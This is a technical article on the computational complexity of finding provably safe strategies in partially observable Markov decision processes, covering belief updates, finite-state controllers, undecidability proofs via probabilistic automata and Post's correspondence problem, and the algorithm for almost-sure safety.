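# Computational complexity of safe strategy synthesis for partially observable planning

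## Planning with a hidden state: beliefs, strategies and safety requirements

Safe strategy synthesis takes a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings and computes a rule for acting that provably keeps the agent out of bad states. In the partially observable version, the agent cannot see the full state of the model. For example, a delivery robot's camera may cover only the next few metres, or a maintenance crew may hear a machine run but be unable to look at its bearings. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which goes back to work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965. Researchers in operations research, robotics and artificial intelligence have used it ever since.

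Depending on the exact safety requirement, finding a safe strategy in a POMDP either takes a great deal of computation or is impossible for any algorithm, but checking a given strategy takes little computation. Researchers have therefore tried to get candidate strategies from people or programs that perform the task in a simulator, and to use mathematics only to check them. To judge how useful such a check is, readers need to understand the POMDP model, beliefs, the kinds of strategy and safety requirement, and a little complexity theory.

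### States, observations and histories

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state, a finite set $A$ of actions and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on earlier states or actions. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the process moves to a state drawn at random according to $P$.

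A POMDP extends an MDP with a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that assigns one observation to every state. Before each action the agent receives $O(s)$ instead of $s$, so two states with the same observation look identical to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition and notes that it also covers noisy sensors, whose reading is random and may depend on the last action, if the set of states is made polynomially larger. If the agent could see the state itself, the model would be an ordinary MDP, called the underlying MDP of the POMDP. The best value in the underlying MDP is an upper bound on the best value in the POMDP, because an agent that sees the state can always ignore the extra information.

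A run of the model produces a path $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 \dots$ of states and actions. The agent sees only the history $z_0 a_0 z_1 a_1 \dots z_t$, where $z_i = O(s_i)$ is the observation of state $s_i$. Many paths can produce the same history, and the agent has to act the same way on all of them.

### The belief and its update

What a history reveals about the current state is a probability distribution over states, the belief. Suppose the belief is $b$, the agent takes action $a$ and then receives observation $z$. By Bayes' rule, every state $s'$ with $O(s') = z$ gets the new probability

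$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'':\,O(s'')=z}\;\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a,s'')}$$

and every state with a different observation gets probability 0. The numerator carries the old belief through the transition function. The denominator is the probability of receiving $z$ at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A robot is in a long corridor whose cells all look alike. Its only action for now is "forward", which moves it one cell ahead with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities in its grid world. The robot starts in cell 1, so the initial belief over the first three cells is (1, 0, 0). Every cell yields the same observation, so the denominator in the belief update is always 1 and the numerator is the new belief. After one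 move the belief is (0.1, 0.9, 0), and after a second it is (0.01, 0.18, 0.81). The robot is still in cell 1 only if both moves failed, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It is in cell 2 if exactly one failed, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and in cell 3 if both succeeded, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A window in cell 3 gives the robot a landmark. After two moves, the robot sees the window with probability 0.81, in which case its belief becomes (0, 0, 1). If it sees bare wall instead, the update divides the other two probabilities by 0.19 and gives roughly (0.053, 0.947, 0).

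Without landmarks, even a model with two states, one action and one observation can produce infinitely many beliefs. If the corridor is shortened to two cells, with a wall at the far end, a forward move in cell 2 leaves the robot in cell 2. The probability of still being in cell 1 after $n$ moves is $0.1^n$, so the successive beliefs are (0.1, 0.9), (0.01, 0.99), (0.001, 0.999) and so on, all of them different.

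The belief seems to offer a way around partial observability, because the agent can compute it from the history and it determines the probability of everything that may happen next. We can therefore build a fully observable model, the belief MDP, whose states are the beliefs of the original model. Action $a$ leads from $b$ to $b'$, the updated belief after observation $z$, with the probability in the denominator above. If no action leads out of a bad state, an agent can be as safe using only its current belief as it could using the full history.

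This new model is infinite, since there are uncountably many probability distributions over even two states. From one starting belief the agent can reach only countably many beliefs, because each step offers at most $|A| \cdot |Z|$ successors, but with four actions and three observations that bound is about 62 billion sequences after ten steps. If a requirement covers only a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can stop there, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that such bounded questions are decidable. Requiring safety forever sets no such limit. If the question is only whether a requirement is certain to be met, an algorithm can drop the exact probabilities and keep the belief support, the set of states with positive probability. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains that this makes the model finite again, though exponentially large in the number of states.

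### Strategies and their memory

A strategy, often called a policy, is a rule that maps each history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. It is deterministic if it maps every history to a single action, and randomised otherwise. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current observation.

Finite-state controllers lie between memoryless strategies and strategies that use the entire history. A controller has a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, one of which is initial. The function $\gamma(n,z)$ gives the action for node $n$ and observation $z$, and $\delta(n,z)$ gives the next node. A memoryless strategy is a controller with a single node. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) describes strategies in general by the same pair, a next-action function and a memory-update function, but allows infinite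 memory.

The grid world of Chakraborty and colleagues is a small example, with four columns and three rows. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and it must avoid the red cells and stay inside the grid. A controller with four nodes can move the robot right three times and then shuttle it forever between a grey cell and the blue cell above it. Three nodes count the steps to the right, and the fourth handles the shuttling, moving up from grey and down from blue. All three steps to the right succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If they do, the robot stays safe from then on, because a failed move up or down leaves it on a safe cell whose colour it can see. Running the controller takes two table look-ups per step, however long the history is.

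### Three meanings of "safe"

Let Bad be the set of states to avoid and Goal a set of states to reach. The literature uses three requirements on a strategy:

- Almost-sure safety: the agent avoids Bad for ever with probability 1.
- Threshold safety: the agent avoids Bad for ever with a probability above a given number $\alpha$, where $\alpha < 1$.
- Reach-avoid: the agent reaches Goal without first entering Bad, with at least a given probability $\lambda$.

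Staying safe for ever is a severe requirement. An agent that runs a one per cent risk at every step survives a hundred steps with probability 0.37 and a thousand with probability 0.00004. Over an infinite run its survival probability falls to zero, so it cannot meet any threshold above zero. A strategy can take risks early on and still satisfy threshold safety, as the four-node controller does, but its risk per step must fall towards zero.

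A reach-avoid requirement also rules out standing still. Carr and colleagues use such requirements for motion planning, for example requiring a probability of at least 90% of reaching the goal area without crashing. They combine them with limits on expected cost, such as at most ten steps on average.

The two-cell corridor shows how the requirements come apart. Give the robot a second action, "turn", which always works. In cell 2 it leads through a door to the charging station, the goal. In cell 1 it leads down a stairwell, the bad state. The two cells still look alike. How well the robot does depends on what its strategy can remember:

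| Strategy | Memory | Probability of reaching the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Always forward | none | 0 |
| Turn at once | none | 0 |
| At each step, turn with probability 0.01, otherwise forward | none, but randomised | 0.989 |
| Forward three times, then turn | 4 nodes | 0.999 |
| Forward until in cell 2, then turn | sees the state | 1 |

A robot that always goes forward is almost surely safe but never reaches the goal. A robot with a counter can make $n$ moves before it turns and succeed with probability $1 - 0.1^n$, so it can meet any reach-avoid threshold below 1. It cannot meet a threshold of exactly 1, because whenever it turns there is a small probability that it is still in cell 1. Only an agent that sees the state, as in the underlying MDP, reaches the goal with probability 1.

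The randomised entry needs no counter. If the robot turns with probability $q$ at each step, it reaches cell 2 before its first turn with probability

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-q)}{0.9 + 0.1\,q},$$

which approaches 1 as $q$ shrinks. The price is time: at $q = 0.01$ the robot takes a hundred steps on average to make its turn. Carr and colleagues illustrate the same exchange with a small POMDP in which three states look alike. The best deterministic memoryless strategy there reaches the goal with probability 2/3, randomised memoryless strategies come as close to 1 as one likes, and a deterministic strategy with memory attains 1. For strategies that may use the full history, coin-flipping brings no gain in safety. It helps where memory is short, and this will matter for strategies learned from people, whose memory nobody can read off.

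According to *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017), a memoryless deterministic strategy always attains the best reach-avoid probability in an MDP, but attaining the best value in a POMDP may take infinite memory. For threshold safety, however, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any strategy keeps the agent safe with probability above $\alpha$, then some finite-state controller does too. Because the inequality is strict, the controller can fall slightly short of the best possible value and still meet the requirement.

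### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the resources an algorithm needs to answer them grow with the size of the input. Here the question is whether a given POMDP has a strategy that meets a given requirement. The input consists of the requirement and the POMDP, written out as lists of states, actions, observations and probabilities. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size, and P is the class of problems that such algorithms solve.

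NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a given list of 300 names in moments, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the candidates. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open problem in December 2026.

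PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$ of the input size $n$. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME contains the one before it. Mathematicians do not know which neighbouring classes differ, but they have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME.

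A reduction from problem X to problem Y efficiently translates every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast method for Y would also solve X quickly. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables or their negations. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore put all of NP into P. A proof that a planning problem is EXPTIME-complete is a stronger result, because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P equals NP.

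NP-completeness does not by itself mean exponential running time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer.

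Another class between NP and PSPACE consists of all problems that reduce to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It arises in planning because the probabilities in a randomised memoryless strategy are unknown real numbers, and the chance of success is a quotient of polynomials in them. In the corridor, finding a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 0.95 means finding a $q$ that satisfies one polynomial inequality. With many observations, there are many interacting unknowns.

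Some problems lie outside all these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Whether a problem is decidable can depend on which numbers are allowed as solutions. An algorithm exists for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in real numbers. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, recalls that no such algorithm exists for integers, and reports an October 2026 proof by OpenAI that the same holds for fractions.

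Threshold safety is undecidable but recursively enumerable, meaning that some procedure halts with "yes" on every instance whose answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. If a safe strategy exists, some finite-state controller is also safe, so a program can list all controllers in order of size, check each one, and stop at the first that passes. If no safe strategy exists, the program never stops, and no amount of running time is enough to conclude that the search will fail.

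### Demonstrate, clone, check

Listing all controllers is impractical even when it is certain to succeed. A deterministic controller with $|N|$ nodes is defined by two tables with $|N| \cdot |Z|$ entries each, so there are $(|A| \cdot |N|)^{|N| \cdot |Z|}$ possible controllers. For the grid world, with four actions, three safe colours and four nodes, that is $16^{12}$, or about 281 trillion. Checking a single controller takes little computation. The controller fixes every choice, which leaves a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a cell and a node, of which there are 48 in this case. The probability of safety in such a chain can be computed in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller.

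A demonstrator performs the task in a simulator, and the software records what the demonstrator did under each observation or history. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on those pairs, turns the record into a strategy. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities from the model rather than from samples, then determines whether the strategy meets the requirement. If it fails, the checker can supply a counterexample, a set of paths or states that shows where the strategy goes wrong, and the demonstrator can practise those situations in the simulator. Carr and colleagues use a human demonstrator at a game-like screen. Chakraborty and colleagues use a planning program that estimates good actions by sampling, and the learner extracts a finite-state controller from its output.

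A clone needs checking even when the demonstrator is good, because it can copy flawless runs faithfully and still fail. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-cell corridor watches the robot from above and sees which cell it is in. This privileged demonstrator moves the robot forward until it reaches cell 2, then turns it, and succeeds every time. On average a run contains 10/9 forward moves and one turn, all recorded under the same observation because the robot cannot tell the cells apart. A memoryless clone that reproduces these proportions turns with probability $q = 9/19$ at each step. By the formula above, its success probability is exactly 0.5, so on average half the runs end with the robot going down the stairs.

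A model checker would compute that 0.5 at once, but this would not show that the corridor has no better strategy, since a failed check rules out only the strategy checked. The underlying MDP provides an upper bound on the value of any strategy. A clone whose value equals this bound cannot improve, and no demonstrator can help meet a requirement above it. In the corridor the bound is 1, so it does not determine whether a better strategy exists.

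A passed check also shows only that the controller meets the requirement in the model. Suppose the robot must arrive safely with probability at least 0.995. In the model, the wheels slip with probability 0.1, and the controller with three forward moves passes with $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$. If the real robot's wheels slip with probability 0.2, its chance of arriving safely is $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$, and the controller fails the requirement.

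## Proofs that no algorithm decides safety above a threshold

### A fixed number of steps

Suppose a robot only has to reach its goal within $T$ steps or stay safe for $T$ steps, where $T$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model. A program can find the best strategy by searching the tree of histories. At each history it tries every action, adds up the results over the observations that may follow, and keeps the best total. The tree has up to $(|A| \cdot |Z|)^T$ branches, so the search takes exponential time, but the program needs to hold only one branch in memory at a time, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

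In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. With full observation it takes polynomial time.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that finding the best blind plan is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. For a formula with $m$ clauses, one clause is chosen uniformly at random, and the agent never observes which. The agent assigns a truth value to each variable in turn, and the state records whether the chosen clause has been satisfied. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can use it and succeed with certainty. Otherwise every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so the agent succeeds with probability at most $1 - 1/m$.

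The NP-hardness proof extends to PSPACE-hardness if a coin toss that the agent can see sets every second variable. The agent then succeeds with certainty only if it has a good reply to every possible sequence of tosses. Deciding whether such replies exist is the quantified Boolean formula problem, the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an optimal strategy most likely has no efficient implementation, even after unlimited computation in advance. An optimal strategy may therefore be too large to store or too slow to run, whether it was cloned or computed. Strategies that are good enough but not optimal may still be small.

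### From planning to a puzzle about strings

Without a deadline, the tree of histories is infinitely deep, so the program above never finishes. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They adapted a theorem about probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963.

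A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time, moving after each letter to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The acceptance probability of a word is the probability that the automaton ends in an accepting state after reading it. The emptiness problem asks whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given number. Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that such an automaton is a POMDP with a blind agent. The letters are the actions, and because the agent never observes anything, its strategy is a word.

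We turn acceptance into a reach-avoid requirement by giving the agent one more action, "stop". This action leads to the goal from an accepting state and to a bad state from any other state. An agent that plays the word $w$ and then stops reaches the goal with exactly the probability that the automaton accepts $w$. An algorithm for reach-avoid planning would therefore also solve the emptiness problem.

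Most authors credit the undecidability of the emptiness problem to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph contains a proof. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traced that proof back to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, and compared it with two later ones. The version that Fijalkow gives takes less than a page. It starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles that carry one string on top and another below. Here is a set of three tiles:

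| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 211 |
| B | 12 | 11 |
| C | 221 | 22 |

The player may use each tile as often as she likes and has to lay a row in which the whole top string equals the whole bottom string. The row C B C A is a solution, since both strings read 221122211. No algorithm decides for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because one can design tiles whose only matching rows spell out the complete run of a given program, and no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program halts.

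An automaton with two states, 0 and 1, can store a string of any length as its probability of being in state 1. We read the digits as a fraction in base 3, starting from the last digit, so that 221 becomes $\frac13 + \frac29 + \frac{2}{27} \approx 0.630$. Since no digit is zero, different strings give different fractions. If a string $u$ has $\ell$ digits and fraction $\theta(u)$, appending it to a string with fraction $x$ gives the fraction $\theta(u) + x/3^{\ell}$. The automaton starts in state 0. When it reads a tile with string $u$, it goes to state 1 with probability $\theta(u)$ from state 0 and with probability $\theta(u) + 1/3^{\ell}$ from state 1. After any row of tiles, the probability of being in state 1 is therefore the fraction of the string read so far.

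Let $p$ be the fraction of the top string and $q$ that of the bottom string. At the start the model tosses a coin to decide which of the two strings to follow. It accepts in state 1 if it follows the top string and in state 0 if it follows the bottom string, so the acceptance probability is $a = \frac12 p + \frac12 (1-q)$. This equals $\frac12$ exactly when the strings match. A requirement sets a minimum and not an exact value, so one more trick is necessary. The model runs two independent copies of this automaton on the same tiles, and "stop" leads to the goal only if the first copy accepts and the second does not. The agent then succeeds with probability

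$$a(1-a) = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 (p-q)^2 .$$

For the row C B C A the numbers develop as follows:

| Tiles so far | $p$ | $q$ | Success probability if the agent stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.630 | 0.889 | 0.233 |
| C B | 0.848 | 0.543 | 0.227 |
| C B C | 0.661 | 0.949 | 0.229 |
| C B C A | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.250 |

A matching row of tiles gives a reach-avoid probability of exactly $\frac14$, and every other row gives less. Stopping before the first tile leads to the bad state, which rules out the empty row. Random choices do not help the agent, because an average of numbers that are at most $\frac14$ can equal $\frac14$ only if some of them do. So this POMDP has a strategy with a reach-avoid probability of at least $\frac14$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

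The model has only 19 states. Each copy has four states, which makes sixteen pairs, and the other three are the start, the goal and the bad state. Rote cites a 2015 result by Turlough Neary that the puzzle is already undecidable with five tiles, so six actions are enough.

### An agent that never has to stop

The construction fails if the agent only has to avoid bad states, because it could then lay tiles forever without reaching one. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011) prevented this in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* by penalizing the agent for continuing.

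In their automata, every tile ends the run with probability at least $\frac12$ by leading to a state that the run cannot leave. After $n$ tiles, the probabilities that encode the two strings have shrunk from $p$ and $q$ to $p/2^n$ and $q/2^n$, but they are still equal exactly when the strings match. Every run also settles in a final state with probability 1, so exchanging the safe and bad final states turns a safety probability of $x$ into $1-x$. The coin toss and the two copies rely on this exchange. In this part of the model, an agent is safe with probability $\frac14$ if it never stops or if it stops after a matching row, and with slightly lower probability if it stops after any other row.

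Stopping after a match now has to be strictly better than carrying on. The model therefore sends half of all runs, chosen at random at the start, to a second part, where the agent is safe only if it stops, with a probability of $c^n$ after $n$ tiles. Altogether, an agent that stops after $n$ tiles is safe for ever with probability

$$\tfrac18 \;-\; \tfrac18 \cdot \frac{(p-q)^2}{4^n} \;+\; \tfrac12\, c^n ,$$

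and an agent that never stops is safe with probability exactly $\frac18$. The constant $c$ has to be small enough that the bonus never makes up for a mismatch. If the longest string on any tile has $z$ digits, two different strings have fractions at least $3^{-zn}$ apart, and $c = 1/(16 \cdot 9^z)$ is sufficient. (The published formula for the two copies lacks a factor of $\frac14$, which does no harm if $c$ is this small.) As before, an immediate stop has to be fatal.

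A strategy can thus be safe with probability above $\frac18$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the result to every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1 by adding runs that are always safe or always bad. The problem becomes decidable if safety must be certain.

The margins in this proof are extremely small. For the three tiles above, $z$ is 3 and $c$ is 1/11,664, and the matching row C B C A raises the probability of safety to about $2.7 \times 10^{-17}$ above $\frac18$.

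### Finite controllers of unlimited size

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finite-state controllers suffice for threshold safety. They take any strategy that exceeds the threshold and follow it for a limited number of steps, until the agent holds a belief from which it can be safe with certainty. They then switch to a controller that guarantees safety by tracking the belief support. The combined controller is finite-state because a finite table covers the first phase and there are only finitely many belief supports to track in the second.

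The proof relies on a lemma that a run which stays safe for ever will, with probability 1, reach a belief under which safety is certain. As stated, the lemma is false, and Chatterjee and colleagues had already given a counterexample in their 2009 paper on qualitative analysis. It can be pictured as a machine with a hidden bearing, which is sound with probability $\frac12$ and cracked with probability $\frac12$. A cracked bearing breaks each day with probability $\frac12$, and a sound one never breaks. After ten days without a break, the probability of a crack has fallen to 1/1025, but it never reaches zero. Half of all such machines run for ever, and their crews never become certain that they are safe.

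The theorem still holds because the agent can ignore very unlikely states. Let $\sigma$ be a strategy that is safe with probability above $\alpha$. The probability that $\sigma$ is safe for $T$ steps and fails later goes to zero as $T$ grows. So for large $T$, almost all of the safe probability lies on histories after which $\sigma$ has very little remaining risk. At each of these histories, we ignore the states from which the remaining risk is not tiny. These states have little probability under the belief, since otherwise the total remaining risk would be larger.

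From the states that remain, $\sigma$ cannot reach a bad state within the next $2^{|S|}$ steps. If it could, the probability of doing so would be at least $\eta^{2^{|S|}}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model, and this would exceed the tiny risk. An agent that can avoid Bad for that many steps, whatever it observes, can avoid it forever, because there are fewer than $2^{|S|}$ belief supports, so one must repeat and the agent can then repeat its choices. The controller therefore follows $\sigma$ for $T$ steps, then acts as if only the remaining states were possible. This lowers the probability of staying safe only by the small probabilities that we set aside. In the machine example, the crew eventually treats the bearing as sound.

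The same result also follows from *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019), which proves that finite-memory strategies can get arbitrarily close to the best long-run average reward in any POMDP. If the agent earns 1 for every step outside an inescapable bad state and 0 for every step inside it, its expected average reward is the probability of staying safe forever.

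A program that lists and checks all controllers would therefore decide threshold safety if the size of a model gave a computable limit on the number of memory nodes needed. The program could check every controller up to that limit and answer "no" if none passed. Since no algorithm decides threshold safety, no such limit exists. In the tile puzzle, for example, a blind controller that visits the same node twice before it stops will loop forever. A row of $n$ tiles followed by a stop therefore takes $n+1$ nodes, and the length of the shortest solution can grow faster than any computable function of the size of the puzzle.

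### Deciding a threshold and approximating the value

No algorithm can compute the best achievable probability of reaching a goal even to within, say, 0.01, which might be enough for an engineer who would not care about a difference of $10^{-17}$. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved in 1989 that this probability cannot be approximated. Fijalkow's main theorem is that no algorithm can tell models where the best probability is 1 from models where it is at most $\frac12$.

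The proof starts from the undecidable question of whether some word has an acceptance probability $x$ above $\frac12$, and builds a game in rounds that amplifies a small advantage of $x$ over $\frac12$. At the start of each round, a fair coin toss sends the run to "left" or "right", and the agent cannot see which. The agent then plays the word $n$ times. Each time, a run on the left stays there with probability $x$, and a run on the right stays there with probability $1-x$. Runs that leave their side go back to the start and wait for the next round. At the end of the round, a run still on the left wins and a run still on the right loses.

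If $x$ is 0.51 and $n$ is 200, wins outnumber losses by about 3,000 to one, since $(0.51/0.49)^{200} \approx 3000$. Almost every round ends without a result, so the agent needs around $10^{60}$ rounds, but a requirement without a deadline allows that. Increasing $n$ brings the success probability arbitrarily close to 1. If no word has an acceptance probability above $\frac12$, a loss is always at least as likely as a win, so the agent wins with probability at most $\frac12$. Rote shows that two actions and transition probabilities of 0, $\frac12$ and 1 are enough for an even wider gap, in which either some word almost certainly succeeds or every word almost certainly fails.

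Pure safety is different, although the literature does not always separate the two. Madani and colleagues list state avoidance among their undecidable problems and add that the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". The claim about approximation cannot hold for threshold safety as defined here, because computable upper and lower bounds converge to the best value $V$.

The upper bounds come from finite horizons. Let $V_T$ be the best probability of avoiding Bad for $T$ steps, which a program can compute by walking through the tree of histories. $V_T$ never increases as $T$ grows, and it is never below $V$. To show that $V_T$ converges to $V$, take a deterministic strategy that attains $V_T$ for each $T$. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these strategies agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those agree on what to do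 after every history of length two, and so on. The strategy built from these shared choices avoids Bad for any number of steps with at least the limiting probability, and hence avoids it forever with at least that probability.

Finite-state controllers give the lower bounds, and a theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues shows that their values can get arbitrarily close to $V$. A program can alternately lengthen the horizon and enlarge the controllers, and halt when the upper and lower bounds are less than 0.01 apart.

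Reachability lacks the upper bounds because a deadline makes a goal harder to reach, so finite-horizon values approach the best value from below, as the controllers do. The argument about agreeing strategies also fails. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind agent that, like the robot in the two-cell corridor, should wait as long as possible before it commits. A longer wait is always better, but the strategy on which all these waiting strategies agree is to wait for ever, and it never reaches the goal.

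The two bounds also show that threshold safety is undecidable only because $V$ can equal $\alpha$ exactly. If $V$ is above $\alpha$, the program finds a controller that proves it. If $V$ is below $\alpha$, some $V_T$ eventually falls below $\alpha$ too, which proves that no strategy is safe enough. The program runs for ever only in a tie, and the tile models are built to produce ties, since their best value is exactly $\frac18$ whenever the puzzle has no solution. Their value is still easy to approximate, because each tile leaves at most half of the runs in either copy undecided, so after thirty tiles at most about one run in a billion is undecided.

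In general, however, the argument gives no useful running time. For example, if a machine breaks with probability one in a million at every step, whatever the agent does, its true value is 0, but $V_T$ is still above $\frac12$ after 690,000 steps. A probability of $2^{-k}$ takes about $k$ bits to write down, so the necessary horizon can be exponential in the size of the model, and the number of histories can be exponential in the horizon.

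### What follows for a particular planning problem

Undecidability is a property of a family of questions. For a single model and threshold, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a particular warehouse robot has a provably safe strategy, or that engineers will be able to find one.

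Even a very narrow family of problems can be undecidable. Rote constructed a single 11-state automaton for which emptiness is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) then reduced the automaton to 7 states and 5 letters. In planning terms, the machine and its controls stay fixed and only the initial belief changes. In the 11-state version, the transition probabilities simulate a universal computer, and the digits of the initial belief encode its input. Nobody knows the initial state of a real machine to hundreds of digits, so the result limits the guarantees possible for a general-purpose planner more than it limits practical engineering.

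The hard models also have features that many applications lack. Their agents are blind, and the outcome depends on a number that accumulates in the belief over an unlimited time. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study POMDPs in which the agent, whatever it does, learns the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. A system that visibly resets itself from time to time has this property. They obtain exact algorithms that work on belief supports for large classes of requirements that must hold with probability 1, including some that are undecidable for general POMDPs. They conjecture that such revelations are common in practice but have not tested this, and it may take up to $2^{|S|}-1$ steps before the first one is possible. Their algorithms do not cover thresholds such as 0.95. For blind agents, Fijalkow lists several classes of automata with algorithms for deciding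 emptiness or approximating the value, including automata in which no word has more than a fixed number of accepting runs.

When demonstrations keep failing the check, a team that requires only safety can compute $V_T$ for longer and longer horizons. A value below the threshold proves that no demonstrator could have succeeded. A team that wants the robot to reach a goal can try the upper bound from the underlying MDP. If that bound is above the threshold, no general method can determine whether the team should look for a better demonstrator or give up.

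## Complexity proofs for certain safety and for limited memory

### Safety with probability one

A fairly simple algorithm decides whether a POMDP has a strategy that stays safe with probability 1, whereas no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some strategy stays safe with probability above 0.95. Every finite path through a model has a positive probability, so a strategy is safe with probability 1 only if none of its paths enters a bad state. Which paths exist depends only on which transitions have a non-zero probability. The same strategies would therefore be safe with probability 1 if the corridor robot's wheels slipped half the time instead of one time in ten.

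The agent can therefore forget the probabilities in its belief and keep the belief support. If it has support $B$, takes action $a$ and observes $z$, its new support is

$$\mathrm{Post}(B,a,z) = \{\, s' : O(s') = z \text{ and } P(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The algorithm starts from a list of all non-empty sets of states and discards every set that contains a bad state. Then, in each round, it discards a set if every action from it can lead, under some observation, to an already discarded set. It stops when a round discards nothing. The remaining sets form the winning region, and an almost surely safe strategy exists if and only if this region contains $\{s_0\}$, the set with only the initial state.

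An agent in the winning region always has an action that keeps it there, and no set in the region contains a bad state. If the algorithm discards $\{s_0\}$ in round $i$, then whatever the agent does, some observation leads to a set discarded in an earlier round, and from there to one discarded earlier still, so the agent may be in a bad state after at most $i$ steps.

A model with hidden loops, which Chatterjee and colleagues use in their 2009 paper on qualitative analysis, makes a good example. From a visible start, chance puts the system into the first position of loop A, which has two positions, or of loop B, which has three. All five positions look alike. The agent has three buttons:

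- Button A is fatal in the last position of loop A, and button B is fatal in the last position of loop B.
- Everywhere else in the loops, A and B move the system one position along its loop with probability ½ and return it to the start with probability ½.
- The reset button returns the system to the start from the last position of either loop and is fatal everywhere else.

If the system has not returned to the start, the agent can work out its support by counting:

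| Steps in the loops | Possible positions | Safe buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A, B |
| 2 | A2, B2 | B |
| 3 | A1, B3 | A |
| 4 | A2, B1 | B |
| 5 | A1, B2 | A, B |
| 6 | A2, B3 | reset |

All six supports belong to the winning region. The algorithm discards the set {A1, A2, B3} in the first round because each button is fatal in one of its positions. In the second round it discards {A1, A2, B2}, because button B is the only one that isn't immediately fatal, and pressing it can lead to {A1, A2, B3}. It discards {A1, A2, B1} in the third round for the same reason. An agent that loses count in loop A can therefore no longer be certain of staying safe, even if it knows exactly where it would be in loop B.

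A model with 20 states has up to $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ supports, and each additional state roughly doubles that limit. Observations can greatly reduce the number. If the 20 states fall into five groups of four indistinguishable states, each observation leaves only the 15 non-empty subsets of one group, for a total of 75 supports. A program can also save space by storing only the sets in the winning region that are not contained in larger ones, because an agent that can stay safe with some set of possible states can also stay safe with any non-empty subset of it. Programs that search for winning regions with SAT solvers do not list the supports.

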